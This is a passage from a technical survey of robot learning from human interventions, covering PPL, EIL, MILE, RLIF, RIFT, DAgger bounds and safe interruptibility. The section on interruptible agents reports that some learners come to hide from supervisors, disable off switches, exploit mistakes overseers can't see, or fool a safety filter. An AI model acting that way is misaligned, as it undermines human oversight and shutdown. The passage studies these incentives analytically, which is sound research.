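ROVE had a higher average success rate than RECAP when the paper compared them on a humanoid. For this comparison, the paper gave RECAP the same penalty at the end of adaptation and labelled only the recovery as positive, so RECAP avoided the worst of the hesitation. The two methods also trained their critics differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of ROVE's lead came from its labels.

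### Applying a correction to the states ahead

PPL, the method in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), relies on the supervisor even more heavily than RECAP does. It applies each correction to states that the supervisor never reached.

A good supervisor steps in early. A driver who takes over one second before a crash would happen steers through safe states, so the record doesn't show what to do closer to the obstacle, where the learner may end up when it drives alone.

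PPL starts by helping the supervisor anticipate danger and take over in time to avoid it. In the driving simulator, the screen shows the car's predicted path over the next ten steps, or one second, assuming it repeats its current action. Dots along the path are green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a collision. During a takeover, blue dots show where the supervisor's own steering will lead. The display updates once a second.

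At each step of a takeover, the program records the supervisor's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ the learner would have taken. It predicts the next $L$ states the car would reach by repeating $a_n$. It then labels $a_h as better than $a_n$ in the current state and in each predicted state. With $L=4$, one human step produces five comparisons.

The learner clones the supervisor's actions in the states where they occurred. For the comparisons, it also minimises

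$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid s)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is 0.1. This loss falls as $a_h$ becomes more probable relative to $a_n$.

Using a correction as a comparison assumes less than using it as a demonstration. When a car is about to hit a van, steering gently to the left may not be the best action, but it is better than driving straight on. Cai and colleagues tested both uses with a program as the supervisor. Cloning the supervisor's actions only where they occurred led to 42 per cent success, while cloning them in the predicted states led to 36 per cent. Adding the comparisons to ordinary cloning raised success to 81 per cent. The comparisons alone gave 4 per cent, so PPL needs real demonstrations too.

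If $L$ is too small, the comparisons don't reach the dangerous states, but if it is too large, they include states where the correction no longer makes sense. For example, a gentle turn that avoids the van now may hit its rear corner if made a second later, when the supervisor would brake instead. In the driving task, success was highest at $L=4$, or 0.4 seconds ahead, and declined for longer horizons. A robot that had to place a ring over a cylinder used $L=6$.

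Cai and colleagues also prove a bound that expresses this trade-off. Let $J$ be the expected total reward, $\pi_h$ the supervisor's policy and $\pi_n$ the learner's. For small enough $\beta$,

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\bigl(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\bigr)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error left over from training. The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the learner visits on its own, and it should shrink as $L$ grows. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the recorded comparisons differ from those the supervisor would give if consulted in each predicted state, and it grows with $L$.

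The bound compares the learner with the supervisor, not with the best possible policy, so it guarantees little if the supervisor is poor. It is also too loose to use for choosing $L$. The square root in the full formula is an upper bound on a distance between the two policies that can never exceed 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ by at least 14 inside the root, so once $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ passes about 0.07, the root exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the distance.

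In the experiment with human supervisors, five students trained driving agents for 10,000 steps per run. PPL's agents completed 76 per cent of test drives without help, using 2,900 human steps. ThriftyDAgger's agents completed 45 per cent with 3,200 human steps. PVP, which trains a value function to prefer human actions, reached 46 per cent with 4,900. None of the reported ablations removed the display of predicted paths, so it isn't clear how much the display helped the supervisors.

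Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows the best action and carries it out accurately, and they tested PPL only in simulation. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, the supervisors' actions beat the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. With supervisors like these, 30 to 48 per cent of PPL's comparisons in the current state could rank the worse action higher, or fewer if some of the apparent errors are just different strategies. PPL would then repeat many of these wrong comparisons in four more states.

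### Choosing between the rules

The methods need different things from the task and the supervisor, and they tend to fail in different ways:

| Method | What it needs | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | A task reward, and people who are consistent where they are right | A large error that people make every time |
| Q-OIL | A task reward, and a record of which steps were human | The bonus spreading to the mistakes before a takeover, if the critics are not separate |
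| ROVE | A success label for each episode, and a marked end of adaptation | Hesitation that counts as recovery because the mark is too early |
| RECAP | A success label for each episode, and reliably good corrections | Poor corrections with positive labels |
| PPL | A way to predict the next states, and a near-optimal supervisor, but no reward | Wrong corrections that spread to predicted states |

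Of these methods, only ROVE and RECAP have been compared on the same tasks, so the success rates don't show which method is best. The choice among them depends more on what the trainer can measure.

A task reward is most useful when the supervisor makes the same mistake every time. If the supervisor always brings the peg down left of the hole and has to search from there, SiLRI and Q-OIL can learn from the reward that a direct approach is faster. PPL cannot learn this because its only information about what is good comes from the supervisor.

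If takeovers begin with a lot of fumbling, ROVE's stages are worth the extra labelling. Someone using Q-OIL in that case could similarly give the bonus only after the operator begins to make progress, although nobody has tested this combination. A trainer who has no reward and uses PPL should first run a pilot to check that the supervisor's actions are usually better than the learner's, and then keep $L$ short.

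## Learning from the decision to intervene

A person who steers badly may still notice quickly that something is going wrong. A learner that trains to avoid interventions uses this judgement without copying the supervisor's actions, so it could in principle become better than the supervisor.

### Early work on "good enough" behaviour

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the supervisor considers a certain set of state-action pairs good enough, leaves the learner alone while it stays within that set, and takes over as soon as it leaves.

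The EIL method trains a network or a simpler formula to score every action, giving good actions low scores. Actions the learner took without interruption should score below a threshold, and its last actions before a takeover should score above it. The supervisor's own actions should score lower than the alternatives. The learner then takes the action with the lowest score.

HG-DAgger uses only the supervisor's actions, and Spencer and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose a car can turn left towards a ditch or right onto a clear road. Whenever it turns left, the supervisor takes over and steers it out. HG-DAgger can learn this recovery perfectly and still turn left every time because its data don't include the left turn, whereas EIL marks that turn as bad.

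EIL also has a guarantee that holds even if the supervisor gives only emergency stops. After enough rounds of training, at least one of the learner's policies stays within the good-enough set nearly as well as the best fixed scoring rule chosen in hindsight would allow. The proof assumes that the training penalty is a convex function of the scoring rule's parameters, which is true of a weighted sum of features but not of a neural network. The guarantee is also weak if the supervisor's standards keep changing, because no fixed rule then fits the data. In a simulated racing game with an inconsistent supervisor, EIL and HG-DAgger both stopped improving early.

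On a real one-tenth-scale car, EIL needed more human steps than HG-DAgger to learn a turn without collisions (311 versus 223). But it drove more smoothly, probably because HG-DAgger had trained mostly on jerky recoveries.

### A model of why people step in

EIL treats the decision to intervene as a simple threshold. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model it as a comparison between what the person would do and what the person expects the robot to do. If $a_h$ is the person's preferred action and $\hat\pi$ is their mental picture of the robot's policy, the probability of an intervention is

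$$\Phi\Bigl(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\bigl[Q(s,a')\bigr]-c\Bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero.

Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar. The person's action has a value of 5, the robot's expected action has a value of 1, and $c$ is 2. The probability of an intervention is $\Phi(2)$, or 98 per cent. If the jar is plastic, the robot's expected action might have a value of 4, and the probability falls to $\Phi(-1)$, or 16 per cent. If the jar is glass but awkward controls raise $c$ to 5, the probability also falls to 16 per cent.

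Under the model, steps without an intervention therefore suggest that the person expected the robot to do nearly as well as they would, or at least not badly enough to justify the effort of intervening. MILE trains the robot's policy together with a second network for $\hat\pi$, so that the two jointly predict when the person intervenes and what the person does.

MILE doesn't separate judgement from skill, however. It assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so it can infer the values directly from a model of their actions. Under this assumption, a supervisor who always brings the peg down left of the hole would also believe that left of the hole is the right place.

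To test the model, ten people supervised a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. In a separate test with a human supervisor, the robot reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three episodes each.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, while people also react to how an attempt has been going. They also assume that people have an accurate picture of the robot's policy. Participants watched three of the robot's attempts beforehand, which probably helped them form one.

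### Using interventions as a reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explicitly separates a supervisor's judgement from their skill. In its example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that something went wrong, even if the braking itself is not worth copying.

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) needs no task reward. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. If the supervisor also takes control for a few steps, those steps go into the training data with a reward of 0.

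Reinforcement learning spreads the penalty back over earlier steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, an action that always leads to one intervention 20 steps later has a value of about −0.82, and one that leads to it 100 steps later, about −0.37. With EIL, someone must choose how many steps before a takeover count as bad, but RLIF can learn from many episodes which actions tend to end in an intervention. If the peg jams only when the gripper has picked it up crookedly, the crooked grasp gets a low value even though the supervisor steps in much later.

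### What the RLIF guarantee assumes

Luo and colleagues describe the supervisor with two policies. The supervisor acts according to $\pi^{\text{exp}}$, which may be poor, and judges the learner by the value function of a reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$, which may be much better. In their simulations, the supervisor intervenes with probability $\beta$ if

$$Q^{\text{ref}}\bigl(s,\pi^{\text{exp}}(s)\bigr) > Q^{\text{ref}}\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr)+\delta$$

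and with probability $1-\beta$ otherwise. With $\beta=0.95$, the supervisor nearly always steps in when the learner's action is worse than their own by more than the tolerance $\delta$, and makes a needless intervention at 5 per cent of the other steps.

Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy that earns the highest possible intervention reward, and let $V$ be the value of a policy averaged over the starting positions. The theorem bounds how far $\tilde\pi$ falls short of the best possible policy:

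$$V^*-V^{\tilde\pi}\;\le\;\min\bigl\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\bigr\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The minimum is the smaller of the reference policy's shortfall and the supervisor's own. The last term covers mistakes too small for the supervisor to act on. Each causes a loss of at most $\delta$, and $\epsilon$ is how often the learned policy disagrees with the supervisor's policy or with the reference policy, whichever is more frequent. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up these losses over the episode.

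With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, the last term is 0.2. If the reward for success is 1 and the reference policy's value is 0.8, the learned policy's value is at least 0.6. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the last term is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. For comparison, wasting one step when success is 20 steps away lowers the value by about 0.008, so the supervisor has to be very strict for the bound to be useful.

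The proof also requires a different supervisor from the one in the simulations. Under the rule above, a learner that copied a weak supervisor exactly would never fall short of that supervisor's actions, so it would trigger as few interventions as any policy could and still be weak. The proof instead assumes a supervisor who intervenes if the learner's action is more than $\delta$ worse than either the reference policy's action, judged by $Q^{\text{ref}}$, or the supervisor's own action, judged by the value function of $\pi^{\text{exp}}$.

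It also assumes that the supervisor's own policy would pass this test. The inequalities in the proof then imply that $V^{\text{ref}}$ and $V^{\text{exp}}$ differ by at most $2\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.4 in the example. If a supervisor judges by a policy with a value of 0.8, their own policy must have a value of at least 0.4. So the theorem covers people who act somewhat worse than they judge, but not people who judge well and can hardly do the task.

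### Weak supervisors with good judgement

The experiments go well beyond what the theorem covers. Luo and colleagues trained supervisor programs of different skill on three simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. A score of 100 corresponds to a very good policy. With the weakest supervisor for each task, the results were:

| | Pen | Walker | Hopper |
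|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's own level | about 10 | about 20 | about 15 |
| Cloning the initial demonstrations | 54 | 44 | 65 |
| HG-DAgger | 29 | 12 | 25 |
| RLIF, random interventions | 28 | 19 | 75 |
| RLIF, interventions based on value | 64 | 103 | 108 |

HG-DAgger performed worse than a policy that cloned only the initial demonstrations, because it also cloned a supervisor who was worse than those demonstrations. RLIF far outperformed its supervisors when their interventions depended on value, but did much worse when the interventions were random.

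A second experiment on the walker varied the quality of the supervisor's judgement. When the supervisor acted badly, better judgement led to a much better learner. RLIF scored 103 with a reference value function from a very good policy, 67 with one from a mediocre policy and 34 with one from a poor policy. With a supervisor who acted very well but used the poor value function, it scored 79, though this result varied too much between runs (±50) to support a firm conclusion.

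These supervisors had unusually good information. A value function from a very good policy estimates the long-term effect of every small movement, and few people can judge a robot that precisely. RLIF's training data also started with 10 to 50 expert demonstrations, which contain no penalties and so give the learner something good to imitate. The demonstrations can't explain the whole result, since RLIF had the same ones when interventions were random, but they may explain how it so far outperformed a supervisor who compared its actions only with their own weak ones.

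The comparison with HG-DAgger is also uneven. HG-DAgger's supervisor stepped in when its action and the learner's differed by more than a threshold, not when the learner's action had a lower value. In another version, the supervisor intervened at random and was in control 85 per cent of the time. With the strongest supervisor on the walker, that version scored 113 and RLIF scored 109, so copying an excellent supervisor can work at least as well as RLIF.

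### RLIF with human supervisors

Luo and colleagues also had a human operator supervise a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success. These results show that one person's interventions can be informative enough for RLIF, but they don't show whether RLIF works when the person's own actions are poor.

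Later results have been less encouraging. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulations, which used human supervisors, RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. HIL-SERL, which receives a task reward, also failed, so the short training time was probably part of the problem. Korkmaz and Bıyık left RLIF out of their real-robot test and compared it with MILE only in simulation, where RLIF mostly did worse. In those simulations, programs intervened in place of people and followed MILE's own model of how people intervene, which gave MILE an advantage.

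Another reason may be RLIF's assumption that supervisors react to the value of the learner's next action, whereas real people seem to react to a lack of progress. When they do, the same movement in the same position sometimes earns −1 and sometimes 0, depending on how long the robot has been stuck. A learner that sees only the current state can't tell why the reward differs, so it needs many more episodes to average this out.

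People's standards may also change. The participants who corrected the more competent robot more readily would have lowered $\delta$ as the learner improved if they had been RLIF supervisors. Old recordings would then contain no penalty for behaviour that the supervisor no longer accepts.

### The policies that nobody stops

The learner may not be able to infer the task even from perfectly timed interventions. For example, a supervisor who only prevents crashes has no reason to stop a lunar lander that stays far above the ground, even though it never lands. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) works out which policies remain possible once the learner avoids interventions, and how a learning method selects among them.

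They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

These frequencies add up to 1. Each possible list of frequencies is a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of state and action. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or cube but usually with many more dimensions.

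Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's overall rate of interventions is

$$\mathcal{I}(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

This is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the polytope. Its lowest value therefore occurs on a *face* of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge, a side or a face of higher dimension. Similarly, the lowest part of a box may be a corner, an edge or a whole side, depending on how the box is tilted.

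If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the face is a single point, and avoiding interventions leads to the best policy. If the supervisor stops only one particular mistake, the face contains a huge number of policies. Pronovost and colleagues measure informativeness by the largest difference in true task reward $r^*$ between two policies on the face:

$$\sup_{d,d'\in\mathcal{D}_{\min}}\;\sum_{s,a}\bigl(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\bigr)\,r^*(s,a)$$

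$\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ is the face with the fewest interventions. The interventions are informative when the gap is small, because it hardly matters which policy on the face the learner finds. When the gap is large, a learner can avoid every intervention and still do the task badly.

An action can be excluded from the face even if the supervisor never stops it directly. For example, the supervisor might not object when the lander switches off its engine high above the ground. But if this makes a later stop unavoidable, no policy on the face switches off the engine there.

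### How RLIF and RIFT choose among them

When the face contains many policies, the details of the learning algorithm decide which one the learner ends up with. RLIF uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a small bonus for varied actions. Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called RIFT, for residual intervention fine-tuning, which adds a penalty for departing from the base policy $\pi_0$ instead. It maximises

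$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their main theorem covers the limit as $\omega$ approaches zero, provided that at least one policy avoids all interventions. In this limit, RLIF and RIFT both choose a policy on the face by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, but with different rewards. RLIF's reward is zero everywhere, so it only maximizes entropy. RIFT's reward is $\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$, which is higher for actions the base policy prefers.

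A lander with only one decision illustrates the difference. It can land, hover or crash, and the supervisor stops it only when it crashes. Landing has a reward of 1, and the other two actions have a reward of 0. The possible policies form a triangle with one corner for each action, and the policies that never trigger an intervention form the edge between landing and hovering. Rewards along that edge differ by as much as 1, the largest gap possible, so these interventions are as uninformative as they could be.

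For a single decision, RIFT's best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$$

Suppose the base policy lands with probability 0.3, hovers with probability 0.1 and crashes with probability 0.6. With $\omega=0.2$, the factor for crashing is $e^{-5}\approx 0.007$, and the lander crashes 1 per cent of the time. As $\omega$ approaches zero, the probability of crashing also approaches zero, and RIFT makes landing three times as likely as hovering, as in the base policy. RLIF ignores the base policy and makes landing and hovering equally likely.

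If the base policy prefers hovering instead, RIFT keeps that preference too:

| | Land | Hover | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy that prefers landing | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| RIFT from this base policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Base policy that prefers hovering | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| RIFT from this base policy | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| RLIF from either | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

RIFT does better than RLIF in the first case and worse in the second. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem completely. Whenever the face contains at least two policies with different frequencies, any fixed way of choosing between them is wrong for some task reward. The missing information has to come from something other than the interventions, and the base policy helps only if it favors the right actions among those that nobody stops.

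### Fewer interventions, not more reward

Pronovost and colleagues describe RIFT as a provable improvement over the base policy. Specifically, they prove that for any positive $\omega$, the ideal solution to RIFT's objective has fewer interventions than the base policy, unless the base policy already has as few as possible. RLIF lacks this guarantee. If a base policy crashes 10 per cent of the time and the bonus for variety is very large, RLIF moves towards choosing all three actions equally often, which raises the crash rate to 33 per cent.

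Fewer interventions can mean less task reward. Suppose another lander chooses between descending and hovering. Descending lands it safely 80 per cent of the time and would crash it the other 20 per cent, while hovering is always safe but never lands it. The base policy chooses each half the time, so it lands in 40 per cent of attempts and the supervisor stops it in 10 per cent. It can avoid every intervention only by always hovering. With $\omega=0.02$, RIFT would descend in fewer than one attempt in 10,000, so it would almost never land.

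By the measure above, this supervisor is perfectly informative, because the face is a single point and the reward gap is therefore zero. But the measure compares policies on the face only with each other, and here the best policy is not on the face. A trainer therefore needs to check both that the supervisor rules out bad policies and that some policy can do the task well without triggering interventions.

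RIFT's loss in task reward can also be bounded, but only under a much stronger assumption. If $\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward for every action that the face allows, RIFT's policy falls short of the best policy on the face by at most $2\epsilon+\log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With three actions, the bound is at least $\log 3\approx 1.1$, which is already more than the lander could lose. Nobody can check the assumption without knowing the true reward.

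### RIFT in simulation

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on a simulated lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. A program with a near-optimal policy stopped the learner whenever its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. Raising the threshold made the stops less informative. RIFT consistently outperformed RLIF, most clearly when the stops were uninformative and the base policy was good. In one lander setting, RIFT succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts and RLIF in 62 per cent. They also varied the delay and noise in the stops.

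In another experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander only for descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, whereas RIFT learned to land. When the researchers made the rule strict enough to stop some of the expert's own landings, RIFT came down more slowly than either the expert or the base policy. If its first attempt failed, it sometimes circled back to try again. So the base policy did not limit RIFT to behaviour it had already seen.

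With a rule based on horizontal motion, some of RIFT's policies crashed into the ground, because the rule did not cover crashes.

The researchers also built a base policy that they expected not to help. They trained it from scratch solely to avoid interventions, so its preferences contained no other information about the task. This policy succeeded almost half the time, and further training with RIFT hardly changed that. The result supports their explanation that RIFT's advantage comes from information about the task in the base policy.

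RIFT depends on how the program records a stop. Normally, when an episode ends, the learner counts the value of everything afterwards as zero. RIFT instead treats the stop as an interruption in the recording and still adds the estimated value of the next state. When the researchers removed the penalty for interventions but let each stop end the episode in the usual way, the learner still put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. It avoided them because ending early meant losing all the later reward for staying close to the base policy.

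These experiments had no human subjects. The lander trained for 2.5 million steps, which would take a person almost 70 hours to supervise at ten steps a second. The supervisors only stopped the learner and never took over, so RLIF did not receive the supervisor actions it can use during takeovers. The results show that RIFT handles uninformative stops better than RLIF, but not how the two methods would compare if the supervisor were a person who also took the controls.

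### When interruptions should not change what is learned

RLIF and RIFT assume that the supervisor steps in because the learner did something wrong. But supervisors sometimes step in for reasons unrelated to the task, and the learner should not adapt to those interventions.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Sorting a box earns a reward of 0.6 and fetching one earns 1, because fetching matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. If both jobs take equally long, fetching earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, though nobody meant to teach it that.

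They call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not change what it eventually learns. Its policy should approach the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, much like the mixed policy of a learner and its supervisor:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a\mid s)=\theta\,I(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-\theta\,I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

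$I(s)$ is the probability that an interruption is called for in state $s$, $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is what the robot does when interrupted, and $\theta$ is the probability that it obeys.

The probability $\theta$ has to stay below 1 during training, because a robot that always obeyed might never learn what happens after the point where people stop it. One schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions lets the robot ignore an interruption with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to a state. That is 10 per cent after 100 visits and 1 per cent after 10,000, and both rates would be unacceptable for an emergency stop that protects people.

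Under this condition, Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, is safely interruptible. Q-learning estimates the value of going outside from the best action available there, fetching a box for a reward of 1. Shutting down is a separate action with its own low value, so it doesn't lower that estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time that is a shutdown, so the value of going outside falls to 0.5. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover a robot that can break itself permanently.

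*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on which next action its update uses. If the update uses the best action, or one drawn from the learner's own policy, the solution is the same as if nobody had overridden anything. Other researchers had suggested that Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently because Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is *on-policy*. But a version of Sarsa that draws the next action from its own policy is still on-policy, and it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does.

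If the update uses the action that was executed, the learner has an incentive to avoid states where overrides reduce its reward. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward can even favour policies that hide from the supervisor, disable the off switch or otherwise avoid triggering an override. A learner that ignores overrides, however, also ignores damage that changes its actions. If a robot's gripper sometimes fails after lifting heavy objects, such a learner has no incentive to stop lifting them.

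HIL-SERL draws the next action from the learner's own policy, so in theory takeovers should not affect what it learns. In practice, the learner can still come to depend on help, because the theory applies to an exact solution, while a neural network has to extrapolate in states where the supervisor always takes over.

RLIF and RIFT include the penalty for interventions in the reward, so changing the update would not make the learner ignore interventions. The learner gains from anything that prevents the supervisor from stepping in, including mistakes the supervisor can't see. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which the learner found ways to fool an automatic filter that blocked dangerous actions.

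A team can use both approaches if it records why each intervention happened. If the supervisor stops the arm because the peg is about to jam, the step before the stop should get the penalty. If the supervisor stops it because a colleague is walking past, that step should get no penalty, and the update should add the estimated value of the next state, as it would if the episode had continued.

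## What can be proved when the system imitates its supervisor

RLIF and RIFT come with guarantees about learners that avoid interventions. The guarantees for learners that copy their supervisor are older and simpler. They limit how much worse the learner can be than the supervisor, so they guarantee little if the supervisor does the task badly.

### The cost of cloning

Suppose the robot pays a cost of 1 at every step when the peg is not yet in the hole. An episode has $T=200$ steps, so the worst possible total is 200. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy and $\pi_h$ the supervisor's policy. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the supervisor's, averaged over the states that the *supervisor* visits. Ross and colleagues state the classical bound, which holds for any task with costs between 0 and 1 per step:

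$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_h)+T^2\epsilon$$

This is because a clone and a supervisor that start from the same position pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement is $\epsilon$ at an average step, so the chance of at least one in the whole episode is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, the clone may be in states it has no data for, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. That adds at most $T$, so the expected extra cost is at most $T\epsilon \times T = T^2\epsilon$.

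With $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound allows up to 400 extra steps. This is twice the worst possible total, so the bound guarantees nothing. It guarantees at most 20 extra steps only if the clone errs at no more than one step in 2,000.

Errors do compound this way in some tasks. Suppose a learner has to repeat the previous symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, and miscopies it 1 per cent of the time. If it always sees the correct previous symbol, it makes about 2 mistakes in 200 steps. If it sees its own last answer instead, one copying error makes every later answer wrong until a second one reverses it. The expected number of mistakes then rises to about 76, according to a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from Kääriäinen.

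### DAgger and the cost of one mistake

DAgger's bound replaces one factor of $T$ with $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor acts from then on:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_h)+uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in the states the *learner* visits, so it is not the same as the $\epsilon$ in the cloning bound.

The proof considers episodes in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the supervisor acts for the rest. Raising $t$ from 0 to 200 replaces the supervisor with the learner one step at a time. Each increase changes who acts at a single step, in a state that the learner reached by itself. The expected cost rises by at most $u$ if the two would choose different actions there, and otherwise stays the same. With a disagreement rate of 0.01, the 200 changes raise the expected cost by at most $u\times 200\times 0.01=2u$.

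If the supervisor needs ten extra steps to free a jammed peg, and nothing worse can happen, $u$ is 10 and the learner loses at most 20 steps. If the peg can roll off the table, $u$ can be close to 200, and the bound rises back to about 400 steps. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on the supervisor being able to recover from the learner's mistakes.

The proof takes a small $\epsilon$ as given, and the training procedure has to achieve it. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, restate the result in a way that shows what this requires. Let $F_i(\pi)$ be the rate at which policy $\pi$ disagrees with the supervisor in the states that the learner visited in round $i$. If $\hat\pi$ is a policy picked at random from the $N$ rounds of training, then

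$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_h)\le uT\left[\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F_i(\pi)+\frac{\text{Reg}(N)}{N}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the disagreement that remains for the best single policy in hindsight. It is zero if the supervisor is consistent and the learner can represent the supervisor's policy. $\text{Reg}(N)$ is the total amount by which the learner's successive policies did worse than that single policy. A *no-regret* algorithm shrinks the second term towards zero.

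Ross and colleagues get this property by assuming that the training loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, in the policy's parameters. This assumption rules out neural networks, as it did for EIL. Li and Zhang drop it for tasks with a finite set of actions, but their learner needs sample states from everywhere any candidate policy might go. For the peg, those samples would have to include jams and drops.

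The proof can also require a discouraging number of rounds. With a few episodes per round, it needs on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds, which is 4 million for $u=10$. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would need far fewer, and DAgger can work within a few rounds in practice. In a kart-racing game where a human supplied the steering labels, DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. A cloned policy did not improve with more laps of training data, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed few recoveries.

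Neither bound requires a good supervisor. If the supervisor takes 120 steps on average to insert the peg and $u$ is 10, DAgger's bound allows the learner 140 steps, even if a better policy would need only 60. If the supervisor never inserts the peg, their cost is already at the maximum of 200, so no mistake can raise it and $u$ is zero. The bound then adds nothing to the supervisor's cost, but it guarantees only that the learner does no worse than a supervisor who always fails.

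### When the supervisor chooses which states to label

DAgger's proof requires a label in every state that the learner visits. HG-DAgger gets labels only from takeovers, and Kelly and colleagues prove no performance bound for it. No bound can be based only on errors in the labelled states, because the car in Spencer and colleagues' example makes no errors in those states and still keeps turning towards the ditch.

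Takeovers also change which states the learner visits, though this matters less as takeovers become rarer. If a takeover occurs in 5 per cent of episodes, the other 95 per cent run as they would have without a supervisor. But those episodes add no labels, so HG-DAgger collects the least new data when the states visited are most like those the learner will visit alone.

To get a guarantee, the proof needs an assumption about what the supervisor's silence means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How To Guide Your Learner*, suppose that the supervisor takes over whenever the learner's action would add more than $p$ to the total cost. If $f$ is the share of steps under the supervisor's control, and $\epsilon$ is now the learner's error rate in those states after training, then

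$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_h)\le pT+f\epsilon T^2$$

The first term covers the small errors that the supervisor lets pass, and the second covers failures to learn from the takeovers. A stricter supervisor lowers $p$ but raises $f$. The trade-off is easiest to see if most of the learner's errors are cheap. Suppose the extra costs of its actions follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01:

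| Threshold $p$ | Steps under human control | $pT$ | $f\epsilon T^2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 13.5% | 4 | 54 | 58 |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 0.005% | 20 | 0.02 | 20 |

When the threshold is zero, the supervisor does everything and the bound is the same as for cloning. Liu and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen threshold, the total grows only slightly faster than $T$ if serious errors are as rare as in this example. They plotted the errors in a driving simulator and six Atari games and found that this condition nearly always held.

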